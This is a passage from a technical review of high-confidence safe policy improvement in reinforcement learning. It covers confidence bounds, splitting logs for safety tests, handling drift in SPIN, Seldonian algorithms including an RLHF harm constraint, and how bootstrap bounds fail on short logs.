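| 1% | 2.33 | 56% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 27% | 1,550 |

Lowering α from 5% to 0.1% takes two and a half times as many episodes. With the same 620 episodes, an operator using the stricter level would keep the baseline nearly three times out of four, even though the candidate is better. If the current treatment is poor, keeping it harms patients in a way that α does not measure.

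### Why the winning bound can't certify itself

A bound is valid if the policy was chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues give the smallest case in which a search breaks this condition. An algorithm tests two policies on the whole log and returns one that passes. Each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to α, so the algorithm can return a bad policy with probability up to 2α.

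The problem is much worse with many policies. Suppose the baseline's performance is 0.50 and a search compares 1,000 policies, all with a true performance of 0.48. Their estimates are independent and normal, with a standard error of 0.02. For any one policy, the 95% lower bound reaches 0.50 only if the estimate is at least 0.533, which happens in 0.4% of logs. But the search picks the highest of the 1,000 bounds, which reaches 0.50 in 98% of logs. The winner's estimate is typically about 0.545 and its bound about 0.512, so the operator sees a policy that seems to beat the baseline with 95% confidence. On a fresh log of the same size, that policy's bound would reach 0.50 only 0.4% of the time.

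Estimates from a single log are not independent. Similar policies have similar weights, so their bounds rise and fall together, and searching 1,000 similar policies may raise the chance of deploying a worse one no more than searching a handful of very different ones. But a gradient search moves through a continuous range of policies towards those whose bounds are inflated by noise.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The Bonferroni correction deals with it by testing each of k policies at α/k, which keeps the total error rate at or below α even if the estimates are dependent. With 1,000 policies and α = 5%, each test has a failure rate of 0.005% and a margin of 3.89 standard errors instead of 1.64. The correction doesn't directly apply to a search over continuous policy parameters, because k would be infinite.

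### Splitting the log

Both central papers solve the problem by dividing the log. The search sees only the training set and proposes one candidate, and the safety test then computes that candidate's bound from the test set. Once the training set is fixed, so is the candidate, and the test episodes had no influence on it. For any training set, therefore,

Pr( candidate is worse than the baseline and passes ) ≤ Pr( bound exceeds the candidate's performance ) ≤ α

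The probability of deploying a worse policy stays at or below α when averaged over training sets. The argument doesn't depend on how the search works, and Thomas and colleagues note that any algorithm that learns from a fixed log could supply the candidate. But the operator must run the test only once, because re-splitting the log until a candidate passes brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

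The best way to split the log between the search and the test depends on which step is short of data. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test episodes. Keeping four fifths of the log for the test, as Thomas and colleagues do, makes the margin about 12% wider than using the whole log would. Keeping half makes it 41% wider, and keeping a fifth more than doubles it. But a search with very little data may find no policy worth testing.

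Chandak and colleagues split the data evenly between the search and the test in their main experiments, and tried two other splits on a simulated recommender system. Without drift, the even split gave the largest average gain over the baseline, 0.62, compared with 0.56 when the search got three quarters of the data and 0.48 when it got one quarter. With drift, giving the search three quarters was the worst split at every speed of drift. At the slowest speed, its gain was 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the even split and 0.29 when the test got three quarters. This fits the extra noise in forecasts, which makes test data more valuable.

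A drifting environment also restricts how episodes can be divided between the search and the test. SPIN splits each new batch of episodes between the two, so both sets cover the full history. If the search used the older half of the log and the test used the newer half, the search would have to forecast across the whole test period.

### When the baseline's own future is unknown

The 2015 test compares the candidate's lower bound with a fixed number, ρ₀. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₀ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Any error in that estimate carries over to the guarantee. If the baseline's true performance is 0.50 but the operator enters 0.48, α limits only the risk of deploying a policy that performs below 0.48.

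Under drift, even a perfect record of the baseline's past would not settle how well it will do next month. SPIN therefore forecasts both policies and computes two bounds from the test set, each with a failure rate of α/2:

- a lower bound L on the candidate's future performance
- an upper bound U on the baseline's future performance

SPIN deploys the candidate only if L, the lower bound on the candidate's performance, exceeds U, the upper bound on the baseline's. If both bounds are correct, the candidate must be better. Each bound is wrong with probability at most α/2, so the probability of deploying a worse policy is at most α/2 + α/2 = α, even if the errors in the two forecasts are related.

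The comparison is very cautious. Suppose each forecast has a standard error of 0.02 and α = 5%. The candidate's forecast must then exceed the baseline's by 2 × 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.078. If the errors are normal and independent, a candidate slightly worse than the baseline passes in only 0.3% of logs, far less often than the user allowed.

A single lower bound on the difference between the policies would need a gap of only 0.047. The required gap would be smaller still if the two estimates tended to rise and fall together, as they do when the policies agree in most states. SPIN's forecasting method could produce this bound by subtracting the baseline's estimate from the candidate's in each past episode and forecasting the resulting series. This works because the difference between two trends built from the same time features is also a trend built from those features.

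### The printed algorithms halve α twice

In the text of Chandak and colleagues' paper, each bound has a failure rate of α/2, but in the appendix's pseudocode the rate is half that. The main algorithm passes α/2 to a subroutine that computes a two-sided interval and splits this value equally between the two ends. The main algorithm then uses only one end of each interval. With α = 5%, each bound has a failure rate of 1.25%, and the whole test has a failure rate of at most 2.5%.

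This mistake errs toward caution. Each margin grows from 1.96 to 2.24 standard errors, and the required gap in the example above grows from 0.078 to 0.090, so SPIN would deploy fewer policies than it could. SPIN's failure rates in the experiments were near 5%, about twice what the test should have allowed if the experiments followed the pseudocode. The paper does not make clear whether the experiments contain the mistake or only the printed version does.

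### Repeated updates

Operators usually update a policy more than once. Thomas and colleagues' incremental algorithm, Daedalus, applies α to each update separately, as does SPIN.

Over 20 independent tests at 5%, the chance of at least one error can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is the worst case, in which every candidate is only just worse than the baseline. If the search usually finds real improvements, few tests can produce an error. In the worst case, 20 updates produce one bad deployment on average. A company that can quickly reverse a bad advertising policy may accept that rate, but a hospital may not.

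A user who wants 5% to cover the whole sequence can divide it by the number of planned updates. With 20 updates, each test gets 0.25%, and the margin grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors. If there is no planned end, the user can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time, since these add up to 5%. The tenth test gets only 0.005%, so improvements soon become very hard to confirm.

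The choice of baseline also matters more when updates repeat. Daedalus, as tested, keeps ρ₀ fixed at the initial policy's estimated performance. This suits an operator who wants never to do worse than the initial policy, but a later update can lose some of the gains made since. Thomas and colleagues mention raising ρ₀ to match the best policy found so far. If the test compares each candidate with the policy currently running, deploying a worse policy lowers the baseline for the next test, and several small mistakes can add up to a large loss.

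### Using test data again

After Daedalus accepts a new policy, it throws away the test set and starts collecting another. This keeps each test independent of the candidate, but it wastes a lot of data. In the mountain-car experiments, 40 of the 50 episodes in each batch went to the test set. Keeping ten batches would give 400 test episodes and a margin about a third as wide as one batch gives.

Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps all its test data, and SPIN does the same. Later candidates then depend indirectly on the test data, because the result of one test determines which policy runs next, and that policy produces new training data that shape the next candidate. The algorithm tests this candidate partly on the old test episodes. Thomas and colleagues compare this to using an experiment's results to help choose a hypothesis and then testing the hypothesis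 on the same results. The weighted returns of the old test episodes may no longer be unbiased estimates of the new candidate's performance.

They defend the reuse because they expect the old test data to have little influence on which candidate comes next, and because they expect the conservatism of the concentration inequality to far outweigh the resulting error. The second reason does not apply to the bootstrap, since a BCa bound has an error rate of about α even without reuse, which leaves no margin to absorb the bias. Chandak and colleagues argue from their experiments that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a stationary environment.

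The claim that test data have little influence on later searches is plausible for SPIN, where they can affect those searches only through whether each test passed or failed. After one test, the old data could have led to at most two different next candidates, so the error rate of the next test is at most 2α. After k tests there are up to 2ᵏ possible next candidates, so the limit is 2ᵏα, which for α = 5% exceeds 100% by the sixth test. The true error rate is probably far smaller, but neither paper proves this. Test data have slightly more influence in Daedalus2, which also uses them to decide which accepted policy to run.

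### Safe, semi-safe and Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it meets the requirement in every stationary environment, however the user tunes its settings. Their term for an algorithm is "semi-safe" when its guarantee rests on something plausible but not strictly true, such as the average of the weighted returns being normally distributed. Their algorithm is safe with the concentration inequality but only semi-safe with the t-test or BCa. They argue that the extra assumption may matter little in practice, since even the safe version assumes a stationary environment and real environments are seldom perfectly stationary.

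SPIN is closer to the semi-safe methods because its guarantee needs the right time features and holds only in the limit as the log grows.

Thomas and five co-authors extended the design beyond policy improvement in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, published in Science in 2019. They named the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must satisfy

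Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

For policy improvement, g(π) = ρ₀ − ρ(π), while for other tasks g might measure how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. The usual structure is the same as in 2015. Under the framework, "No Solution Found" is acceptable by definition, so the operator needs a tolerable fallback.

### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Chittepu and colleagues train the reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness.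 The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a whole response is one action.

Chittepu and colleagues' algorithm maximises helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on harm. The average cost of the responses, plus four times the t-test margin for a training batch and twice the margin for the future test set, must stay below a threshold. They chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment to allow for overfitting to the training data. The 2015 search does not widen its predicted margin in this way, but its cross-validated version guards against overfitting by limiting how far the candidate can move from the initial policy. Chittepu and colleagues' safety test then computes a t upper bound on the candidate's average cost over prompts kept out of training.

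The test needs no importance weights, because the candidate can answer the held-out prompts before any user sees it, and the cost model can score the answers. This removes the long tail that makes t-tests doubtful for logged returns. But the guarantee covers only the cost model's average score. That score may differ from actual harm, and many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the average cost is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. They acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

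They checked the guarantee with only 30 runs of the method, using α = 10% and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. None of the runs returned an unsafe model, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment gives no evidence about how often the test would stop an unsafe model.

### Overriding the baseline only where the evidence is clear

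A test that accepts or rejects a whole policy can waste good evidence. Suppose a log clearly shows that a drug helps older patients but leaves its effect on younger ones uncertain. A candidate policy that changes the treatment of both groups may fail the test because the data on younger patients are noisy.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step problems with two possible treatments and lets the policy decline to decide in some cases. The algorithm uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimate and the others that do nearly as well. Where one of these near-best policies disagrees with the top policy, the algorithm can abstain, and it uses the other half of the data to choose among the resulting policies. During this search, it scores an abstention as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus. A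 larger bonus makes the algorithm abstain more often.

The algorithm produces a deployable policy by replacing every abstention with the baseline's choice. It repeats the process for several bonus levels and tests the resulting policies in turn on held-out data until one passes. The test uses a lower bound on the difference between candidate and baseline. Cases where the two policies agree add nothing to that difference, so abstaining removes noise from the test as well as avoiding risky decisions. With the five bonus levels used in the experiments, a Bonferroni correction sets each test at the 1% level and widens the margin from 1.64 to 2.33 standard errors.

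On simulated data, Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstention method with the concentration-inequality and t-test versions of the 2015 algorithm, but not with BCa. They also tried a simpler method that picks the policy with the highest estimate and tests it with the same lower bound on the difference, which isolates the effect of abstention. The simpler method did best with 500 or fewer observations. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements most often and gave the largest average gain. Its error rate stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 runs.

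### Doing without the split

If there are only a few policies to choose from, bounds that hold for all of them at once can replace the split. The operator can then choose the policy with the highest bound and rely on that same bound.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring function picks one. A larger N raises the score of the chosen response, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy could rise and then fall as N grew, while the score kept rising.

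Their rule computes a lower bound on each candidate N's improvement over the plain model (N = 1). It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. Because the bounds hold simultaneously, the risk of choosing something worse than the plain model stays near the intended level in large samples. Making the bounds simultaneous widens the margin modestly. With eight candidate values and α = 5%, even a Bonferroni correction would increase it only from 1.64 to 2.50 standard errors.

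The importance weights are also unusually mild. If there are no ties and F is the probability that a random response scores lower than the logged one, the logged response has weight

N × Fᴺ⁻¹

The operator can estimate F by drawing more responses from the model, without knowing the probability of any response. The weight never exceeds N, however long the response is. For N = 8, a logged response in the middle of the range has a weight of about 0.06, and one near the top has a weight close to 8.

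Simultaneous bounds become wide when they cover hundreds or thousands of policies. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) combine these bounds with a selection method that depends only weakly on any single observation. They designed it for online experiments, where effects are small compared with the noise. A policy that looks good on one half of such data often fails on the other half, and correcting for every policy in a large set leaves the tests too weak to detect much.

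SNPL uses the whole dataset to shortlist policies and then again to compute their bounds. It can reuse the data because its selection is stable, a property borrowed from differential privacy, which studies how to publish results that reveal little about any one person in the data. In the simplest form of the argument, any shortlist is at most e^ε times as likely given the actual data as it would be given an independent dataset. A wrong bound is then also at most e^ε times as likely as it would be if the data had played no part in the selection. For ε = 0.5 the factor is 1.65, so computing the bounds at a failure rate of 3% keeps the overall rate below 5%. A smaller ε requires less correction but makes the selection more random, and therefore less likely to include the best policy.

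Cho and colleagues also broaden the meaning of "worse". For example, a company may want text messages that bring users back without raising its messaging costs too much. SNPL lets the operator set a tolerance for each outcome, and α limits the probability that the chosen policy violates any of these tolerances. In the version that holds for any sample size, the main part of the margin grows with the square root of ln(3 × policies × outcomes / 2α). With one outcome and α = 5%, the margin for a shortlist of ten policies is about a quarter narrower than for the full set of 1,000, before the correction for stability.

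Cho and colleagues report that, on data from a real text-message application, SNPL found acceptable policies up to 300% more often than other methods and found gains up to 150% larger. But SNPL requires a finite list of policies and one-step decisions. Its guarantee doesn't cover searches over continuous parameters with long episodes, like those of Thomas and colleagues and of SPIN, which still need separate test data.

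## How have these methods performed in experiments?

Thomas and colleagues tested their 2015 algorithm on three problems. The first was a four-by-four gridworld in which the agent loses a point for every step and has at most ten steps to reach the opposite corner. The initial policy there was a decent handmade one with room for improvement. The second was mountain car, in which a weak car must get out of a valley. The third was choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, which is almost the same as the earlier advertising example but uses data from a different Fortune 20 company. In all three, α was 5% and the baseline was an estimate of the initial policy's performance.

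### How many episodes each bound needed

The first experiment on mountain car tested a single policy update on logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 episodes, with 100 trials. With 50 episodes, the concentration inequality never led to a change of policy. It needed 900 episodes to produce improvements, or 400 with cross-validation. The t-test needed less data, and BCa needed the least. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

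They then ran the incremental version, Daedalus2, on all three problems. The bounds ranked in the same order, and BCa confirmed improvements with as few as 50 episodes. That was the smallest batch they tried, so fewer might have been enough. The reduction from 900 episodes to 50 is 18-fold, but this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the algorithm and the single-update runs covered only four log sizes. BCa performed best, but it lacks the concentration inequality's guarantee.

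Repeated updates also made better use of the data. With 200 mountain-car episodes and either the t-test or BCa, a single update reached about 0.6 on a 0-to-1 performance scale, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each policy that Daedalus2 accepts can collect the next batch, so later episodes come from better policies and give tighter bounds on even better ones. Importance weights often become extreme as policies become nearly deterministic, but Thomas and colleagues saw no instability when this happened.

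They also tried conservative policy iteration, an older method with a theoretical guarantee of steady improvement. On the gridworld, it needed more than the 1,400 episodes shown in their plots to change the policy once.

### Why the error rates were so low

Thomas and colleagues checked whether an accepted policy was better by measuring each policy's performance over thousands of fresh simulated episodes. They did this for the advertising problem too, using a simulator based on the company's data, so no real visitor saw an advertisement chosen by one of the new policies.

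| | Gridworld | Mountain car | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes per batch | 100 | 50 | 50, rising to 500 |
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Simulated episodes used to measure performance | 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Rate of wrongly accepted policies | 0 | below 0.6% | 0 |

The allowed mistake rate was 5%. The advertising experiment had no mistakes, but with only ten runs, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mistake rate of up to 26%. The gridworld experiment also had no mistakes, and with 100 runs the upper limit is 3%.

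The 0.6% error rate for mountain car presumably counts individual tests, because one bad run in 100 would give a rate of 1%. Each run of 900 episodes, in batches of 50, contains 18 tests, so 100 runs contain 1,800 tests, and 0.6% of those is about 11. If each mistake occurred in a different run, roughly one run in ten would have included the deployment of a worse policy.

The low rates also depend on how easy it was to improve on the initial policies. If only one candidate in ten is worse than the baseline, an ordinary 5% test gives an overall error rate of at most 0.5%. A rate below 0.6% therefore isn't evidence that the bounds are much more cautious than their stated error rate implies. The 2015 paper does not include a harder experiment that starts from the best possible policy, where every change would be a mistake.

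### How SPIN's experiments worked

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulated problems with drift. In the first, a recommender system suggests products to a user whose interest in each product varies in a seasonal cycle. The baseline policy recommends each product with probability proportional to its reward in the first episode's environment, as an expert might have designed it at the start.

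The second problem is insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Before each meal of the simulated day, the policy sets the dose with a formula that doctors give to patients:

dose = (current blood glucose − target blood glucose) / CF + meal size / CR

The algorithm has to choose two constants, CF and CR, to suit the patient's body. Chandak and colleagues created drift by moving the patient's characteristics, such as insulin sensitivity, back and forth between two of the simulator's configurations. The baseline used CF and CR values that were nearly optimal for the patient at the start.

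Each problem had four speeds of drift, from 0 (no drift) to 3, and α was again 5%. The comparison method, called the stationary method below, was essentially the 2015 algorithm. It bounds the average performance over past episodes and so assumes that nothing changes.

Chandak and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 combinations of settings for each method, speed and problem, whereas papers in this field often report only the settings that worked best. They reasoned that the best result shows what an algorithm can achieve rather than what it is likely to achieve. Averaging suits a safety experiment because nobody can try 1,000 settings on a patient and keep the best. The settings included the number of episodes between updates, the number of gradient steps, the weight of the entropy bonus and, for SPIN, the number of time features. They ran each combination ten times on the recommender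 and once on the diabetes simulator, which was slower.

However, an operator uses only one combination of settings, and its violation rate may be well above the average. An average of 5% could come from many combinations with no violations and a few with many.

These experiments were designed so that SPIN's assumption about the trend would often be false. With only two to five frequencies to choose from, the Fourier curve could not always match the true trend. In the diabetes simulator, the body's response to insulin follows nonlinear equations, so the exact form of the trend is unknown. These conditions are closer to practice than a test in which the assumption holds.

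### Counting violations without knowing the true performance

A violation occurs when the policy in use is worse than the baseline policy would have been in the same episode. The diabetes simulator gives only the return of each simulated day, not a policy's exact performance. Comparing single returns would not reliably identify violations, because even the baseline policy does worse than its own average on many days.

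Chandak and colleagues counted no violations for runs that were using the baseline policy, since it can't be worse than itself. For each episode number, they then compared the average return of the runs using other policies with that of the baseline policy, and multiplied the result by the share of runs that had moved away from the baseline.

The diabetes violation rates are much cruder than the recommender's because the procedure, read literally, compares only the average return of all runs using a new policy with the baseline. Suppose that 30% of runs use a new policy in episode 500. The violation rate is 30% if those runs have a lower average return than the baseline, and zero if they have a higher one. A third of the new policies could be worse than the baseline without being counted, as long as the others made up for them, while a small shortfall in the average would count them all as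 violations.

Chandak and colleagues show the diabetes results only as a plot, as does Chandak's dissertation. They report that once there was drift, the stationary method failed far more often than allowed, while SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%. The two methods had similar average gains over the baseline, because the stationary method sometimes deployed better policies than SPIN did but its bad deployments cancelled out the benefit.

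### Results on the recommender

For the recommender, Chandak and colleagues published exact figures and an ablation study, which removes or replaces parts of a method to see how much each contributes. The table gives the percentage of violations.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, half the data for the search | 0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| SPIN, three quarters for the search | 0 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
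| SPIN, one quarter for the search | 0 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| SPIN, search maximises the forecast | 0.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Forecasting without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Stationary method with a safety test | 0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |

Without drift, none of the stationary method's policies was worse than the baseline. At the slowest drift speed, almost one in five was worse, and the rate then fell as the drift got faster. This is surprising, since ignoring drift would seem to do the least harm when the drift is slow.

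Chandak and colleagues attribute the pattern to the width of the stationary method's intervals, which are narrow when drift is slow. Fast drift makes rewards fluctuate a lot within the log. The stationary method treats these fluctuations as noise, so its intervals are wide, few candidates pass, and it mostly keeps the baseline.

Suppose that a product's reward swings smoothly between 0 and 1. Over several full cycles, the swing alone gives the rewards a standard deviation of about 0.35. Over a twentieth of a cycle around the peak, the reward changes by less than 0.01, so a log from that stretch would make the product look consistently excellent when its reward was about to fall. The stationary method's lower bound is therefore closest to its estimate when the log covers a short, unrepresentative part of the cycle.

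The same mechanism explains a surprising result in SPIN's experiments. Under drift, violations were fewest when the search received three quarters of the data, which left the least for the test. A small test set gives wide margins, so the method seldom leaves the baseline and has few chances to do worse than it. As the earlier comparison of splits showed, this split also produced a smaller gain at every speed of drift.

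### SPIN's rates were above the limit

With the even split, SPIN's failure rate exceeded the 5% limit at speeds 2 and 3. Chandak and colleagues fairly describe the rate as near the target, but each figure comes from 10,000 runs, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test probably did worse than these rates suggest. SPIN returns to the baseline whenever a candidate fails, so the share of violations roughly matches the share of tests that wrongly passed a candidate. Without a test, about 40% of the policies were worse than the baseline under drift. If the same share of SPIN's candidates were bad, a valid 5% test would have kept violations to about 2%. Rates of 4.7% to 6.6% imply that the test passed between one in eight and one in six of the bad candidates. This comparison is rough, because the version without a test used all of its data for the search and its deployed policies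 also shaped its later data. But even if every candidate had been bad, a valid test would have kept violations to about 5%, below the highest observed rate of 6.6%.

Several known weaknesses could have contributed to the excess: time features that did not fit the trend, test data that SPIN used more than once, and a bootstrap guarantee that holds only for very long logs. The ablation does not separate their effects. But the excess is small beside the stationary method's 11.9% to 19.8%, so the experiment supports Chandak and colleagues' claim that ignoring drift was the more serious error here.

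### Where the safety comes from

SPIN's search maximises the lower bound, but the ablation includes a version that maximises the forecast instead and is otherwise unchanged. Its violation rates were within 0.5 percentage points of ordinary SPIN's. Removing the test on held-out data raised the violation rate to about 40%. On this evidence, nearly all of the safety comes from that test rather than from the search objective.

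The gains over the baseline policy, on a normalised scale, do not favour maximising the bound either:

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, search maximises the bound | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SPIN, search maximises the forecast | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Forecasting without a safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Stationary method with a safety test | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

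Maximising the forecast did as well as maximising the bound, or slightly better, at every speed. Chandak and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the usual argument for maximising the bound is that its candidates are more likely to pass the test, which should have produced a larger gain.

SPIN's searches were short, and this result may not hold for more thorough ones. A long search with a flexible policy might find many policies with implausibly high estimates, like the one built around a single lucky click in the earlier example. The test would still reject most of them, but the search would rarely produce a useful candidate.

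At the moderate speeds of 1 and 2, SPIN also had a larger average gain than the version without a test, because the test prevented some serious mistakes. At speed 0, where there is no drift, SPIN gained about a quarter less than the stationary method, whose simpler estimate is less noisy. An operator who is confident that the environment is stable would do better with the stationary method.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Chandak and colleagues' paper complained that it lacked an ablation study, and asked about the data split, maximising the bound rather than expected performance, the wild bootstrap, and methods that handle drift without any concern for safety. The published ablation table varies the split, the objective and the presence of a test. The experiments support forecasting combined with a safety test, but they don't show that the wild bootstrap is better than a simpler interval, because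 no version replaces it with, say, a textbook t interval around the same forecast. No version searches and tests on the same data either, so the experiments don't measure how much protection the split gives.

Chandak and colleagues urge caution in quoting their results, because real drift may not resemble the drift they simulated. Both of their problems change in smooth, repeating cycles, which suit Fourier features.

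### Comparisons by other groups

Other researchers have compared their methods with the 2015 algorithm, mostly in its t-test version. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, chose the t-test because it performed well and took little computation. They pointed out that the algorithm tends to stay in one region of the space of policies when it collects each batch with a single policy. Importance weights vary least for candidates that resemble the behaviour policy, so those candidates are most likely to pass the test.

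A one-step example with two actions shows the effect. Suppose the behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.9. The weights have a variance of 0.11 for a candidate that picks A with probability 0.8, and 5.44 for one that picks it with probability 0.2. If half the episodes came from a second behaviour policy that picks A with probability 0.1, the average variance would be 2.78 for both candidates. The mean variance across the two candidates would be unchanged, but neither would have the advantage of less noisy weights.

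Cohen and colleagues deploy several different policies that have passed the safety test and divide the episodes equally among them. They report that, in experiments on three problems, this combined fast improvement with safe performance. The approach depends on having several good policies that differ from one another, and fewer of these remain as policies get close to the optimum.

Laroche and colleagues reported less favourable results when testing their own algorithm, SPIBB, against the 2015 algorithm. They generated 100,000 logs for each experiment and measured average performance across all runs and across the worst 1%. On a five-by-five gridworld with unreliable moves, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The 2015 algorithm was nearly safe even in its worst runs. It was more conservative than ordinary learning without safeguards on small logs and did slightly better on large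 ones, but it stayed well short of the optimum. It had more trouble improving on the baseline when the logs came from random moves.

Laroche and colleagues also generated random problems with 50 states and gave them baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB variants did at least as well as the baseline in their worst 1% of runs.

This doesn't refute the 2015 guarantee, for two reasons. The criterion is stricter than a 5% failure rate, since a method that deploys a much worse policy in 2% of runs meets the 5% requirement but can still fail on its worst 1%. More importantly, Laroche and colleagues report each method at its best-performing setting, which for the 2015 algorithm was α = 0.9, meaning that the user accepts a 90% chance of a worse policy. This choice suggests that at ordinary confidence levels the algorithm improved too little on these logs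 to be competitive.

The same difficulty appears in a much simpler problem. *CSPI-MT* (2024) studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cut-off, so the search chooses only one number. In its simulations, the 2015 algorithm with a bound valid for any sample size found no improvement, although at least half of the candidate cut-offs were better than the baseline. The t-test version found some improvement, but the paper's own methods, which use tighter intervals, gained at least four times as much in some settings.

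*CSPI-MT* also covers the hard case where the baseline is already the best policy, which the 2015 experiments left out. Its guarantee holds only for large samples, and the paper warns that error rates may exceed the limit in this case when samples are small. Choosing the cut-off with the largest estimated gain, without a safety test, led to an error rate above 80%.

These comparisons consistently show that the concentration inequality is too cautious for logs of moderate size and that the t-test version works but misses some improvements. They provide much less evidence about the bootstrap. Cohen and colleagues used only the t-test, the comparison in *CSPI-MT* covers the t-test and the finite-sample bound, and Sawarni and colleagues also left out BCa. No outside group appears to have repeated SPIN's experiments either, so the evidence on the two bootstrap methods' performance comes almost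 entirely from the researchers who proposed them.

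## How do bootstrap bounds fail when there are few episodes?

A bootstrap resample contains only returns that are already in the log. If a policy occasionally causes a disaster and the log happens to include none, resampling will never produce one, and the lower bound will not reflect the risk.

### A disaster missing from the log

Suppose an operator tries a new policy directly, so every importance weight is 1. Each episode returns 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The policy's performance is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than a baseline that earns 0.

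A log of 50 episodes has a 60.5% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no disasters. In that case, every logged return is 1, so every resample averages 1 and the "95%" percentile bound is 1. The operator then switches to a worse policy. If the log contains even one disaster, the bound is −5.06 or lower, so all the errors come from disaster-free logs.

The chance of a disaster-free log doesn't fall below 5% until there are 299 episodes, and even then the bound isn't reliable. With 301 episodes and one disaster, the resample at the 5th percentile contains that disaster three times and averages 1 − 3 × 101/301 = −0.007, just above the true −0.01. The bound is therefore too high in logs with at most one disaster, which make up 19.6% of all logs. At 300 episodes, the bound for a log with one disaster is exactly −0.01, so only disaster-free logs give a bound that is too high, and the error rate is 4.9%.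 The rate falls to 4.0% by 500 episodes and jumps to 12.3% at 501. These jumps occur because the returns take only two values. The skewness formula for the percentile method, which treats the distribution as smooth, predicts 9.6% at 301 episodes, about half the actual rate.

The studentised and BCa methods both divide zero by zero when all the returns are equal. Most software would then produce "not a number", which fails any comparison with the baseline, so the operator would be safe by accident. But if ordinary returns varied a little, say between 0.9 and 1.1, both methods would give a bound close to 1, as would a t-test.

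Rarer disasters are easier to miss. If a policy returns −100 with probability 0.001 and 1 otherwise, 95% of 50-episode logs contain no disasters. The bootstrap bound from such a log is 1, only about 0.1 above the true performance of 0.899. For any number of episodes, there is a policy with returns between −100 and 1 whose disasters are so rare that the bootstrap bound is almost always too high.

### The direction of the error

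A short log usually lacks the episodes that would have the largest importance weights. The sign of the returns determines whether this is dangerous.

In the 20-step advertising example, a fair coin chose the classes in the log, and the new policy picks the first class with probability 0.9. If every episode returns 1, any policy's performance is 1. The weights should average 1, but about 55% of 100-episode logs contain no weight above 2.2, and the average in those logs is typically about 0.04. The lower bound is then far too low, so the operator may miss an improvement but won't deploy a worse policy. If every episode instead returns −1 because of a fixed cost, the same logs give an estimate of about −0.04 and a lower bound well above the true −1. The percentile bound is too high in more than 80% of logs when returns are −1, and in fewer than one in 1,000 when they are 1.

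Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 because their concentration inequality requires non-negative numbers. The rescaling also protects the t-test and the bootstrap from this error. If possible returns run from −2 to 0, a return of −1 becomes 0.5. Missing weights then pull the bound towards 0, which represents the worst possible return.

Rescaling can even correct for a disaster that is missing from the log, if the disaster results from the policy's own choices. Suppose a safe action always returns 1 and a risky one always returns −100. The old policy takes the risky action once in 1,000 episodes and the new policy takes it half the time, so the new policy's performance is −49.5. A log of 50 episodes contains no risky action 95% of the time, and every episode in it then has a weight of about 0.5. With raw returns, the estimate and the bound are both 0.5. With rescaled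 returns they are also 0.5, but this converts back to −49.45, close to the true −49.5. The weights are low because the new policy takes the safe action only half the time, and rescaling in effect counts the other half as disasters.

When chance in the environment causes the disaster, the weights contain no such clue. In the first example they are all 1, and a disaster-free log gives a bound of 1 with or without rescaling. Rescaling also requires knowing the lowest possible return, which may be much lower than the lowest return in the log.

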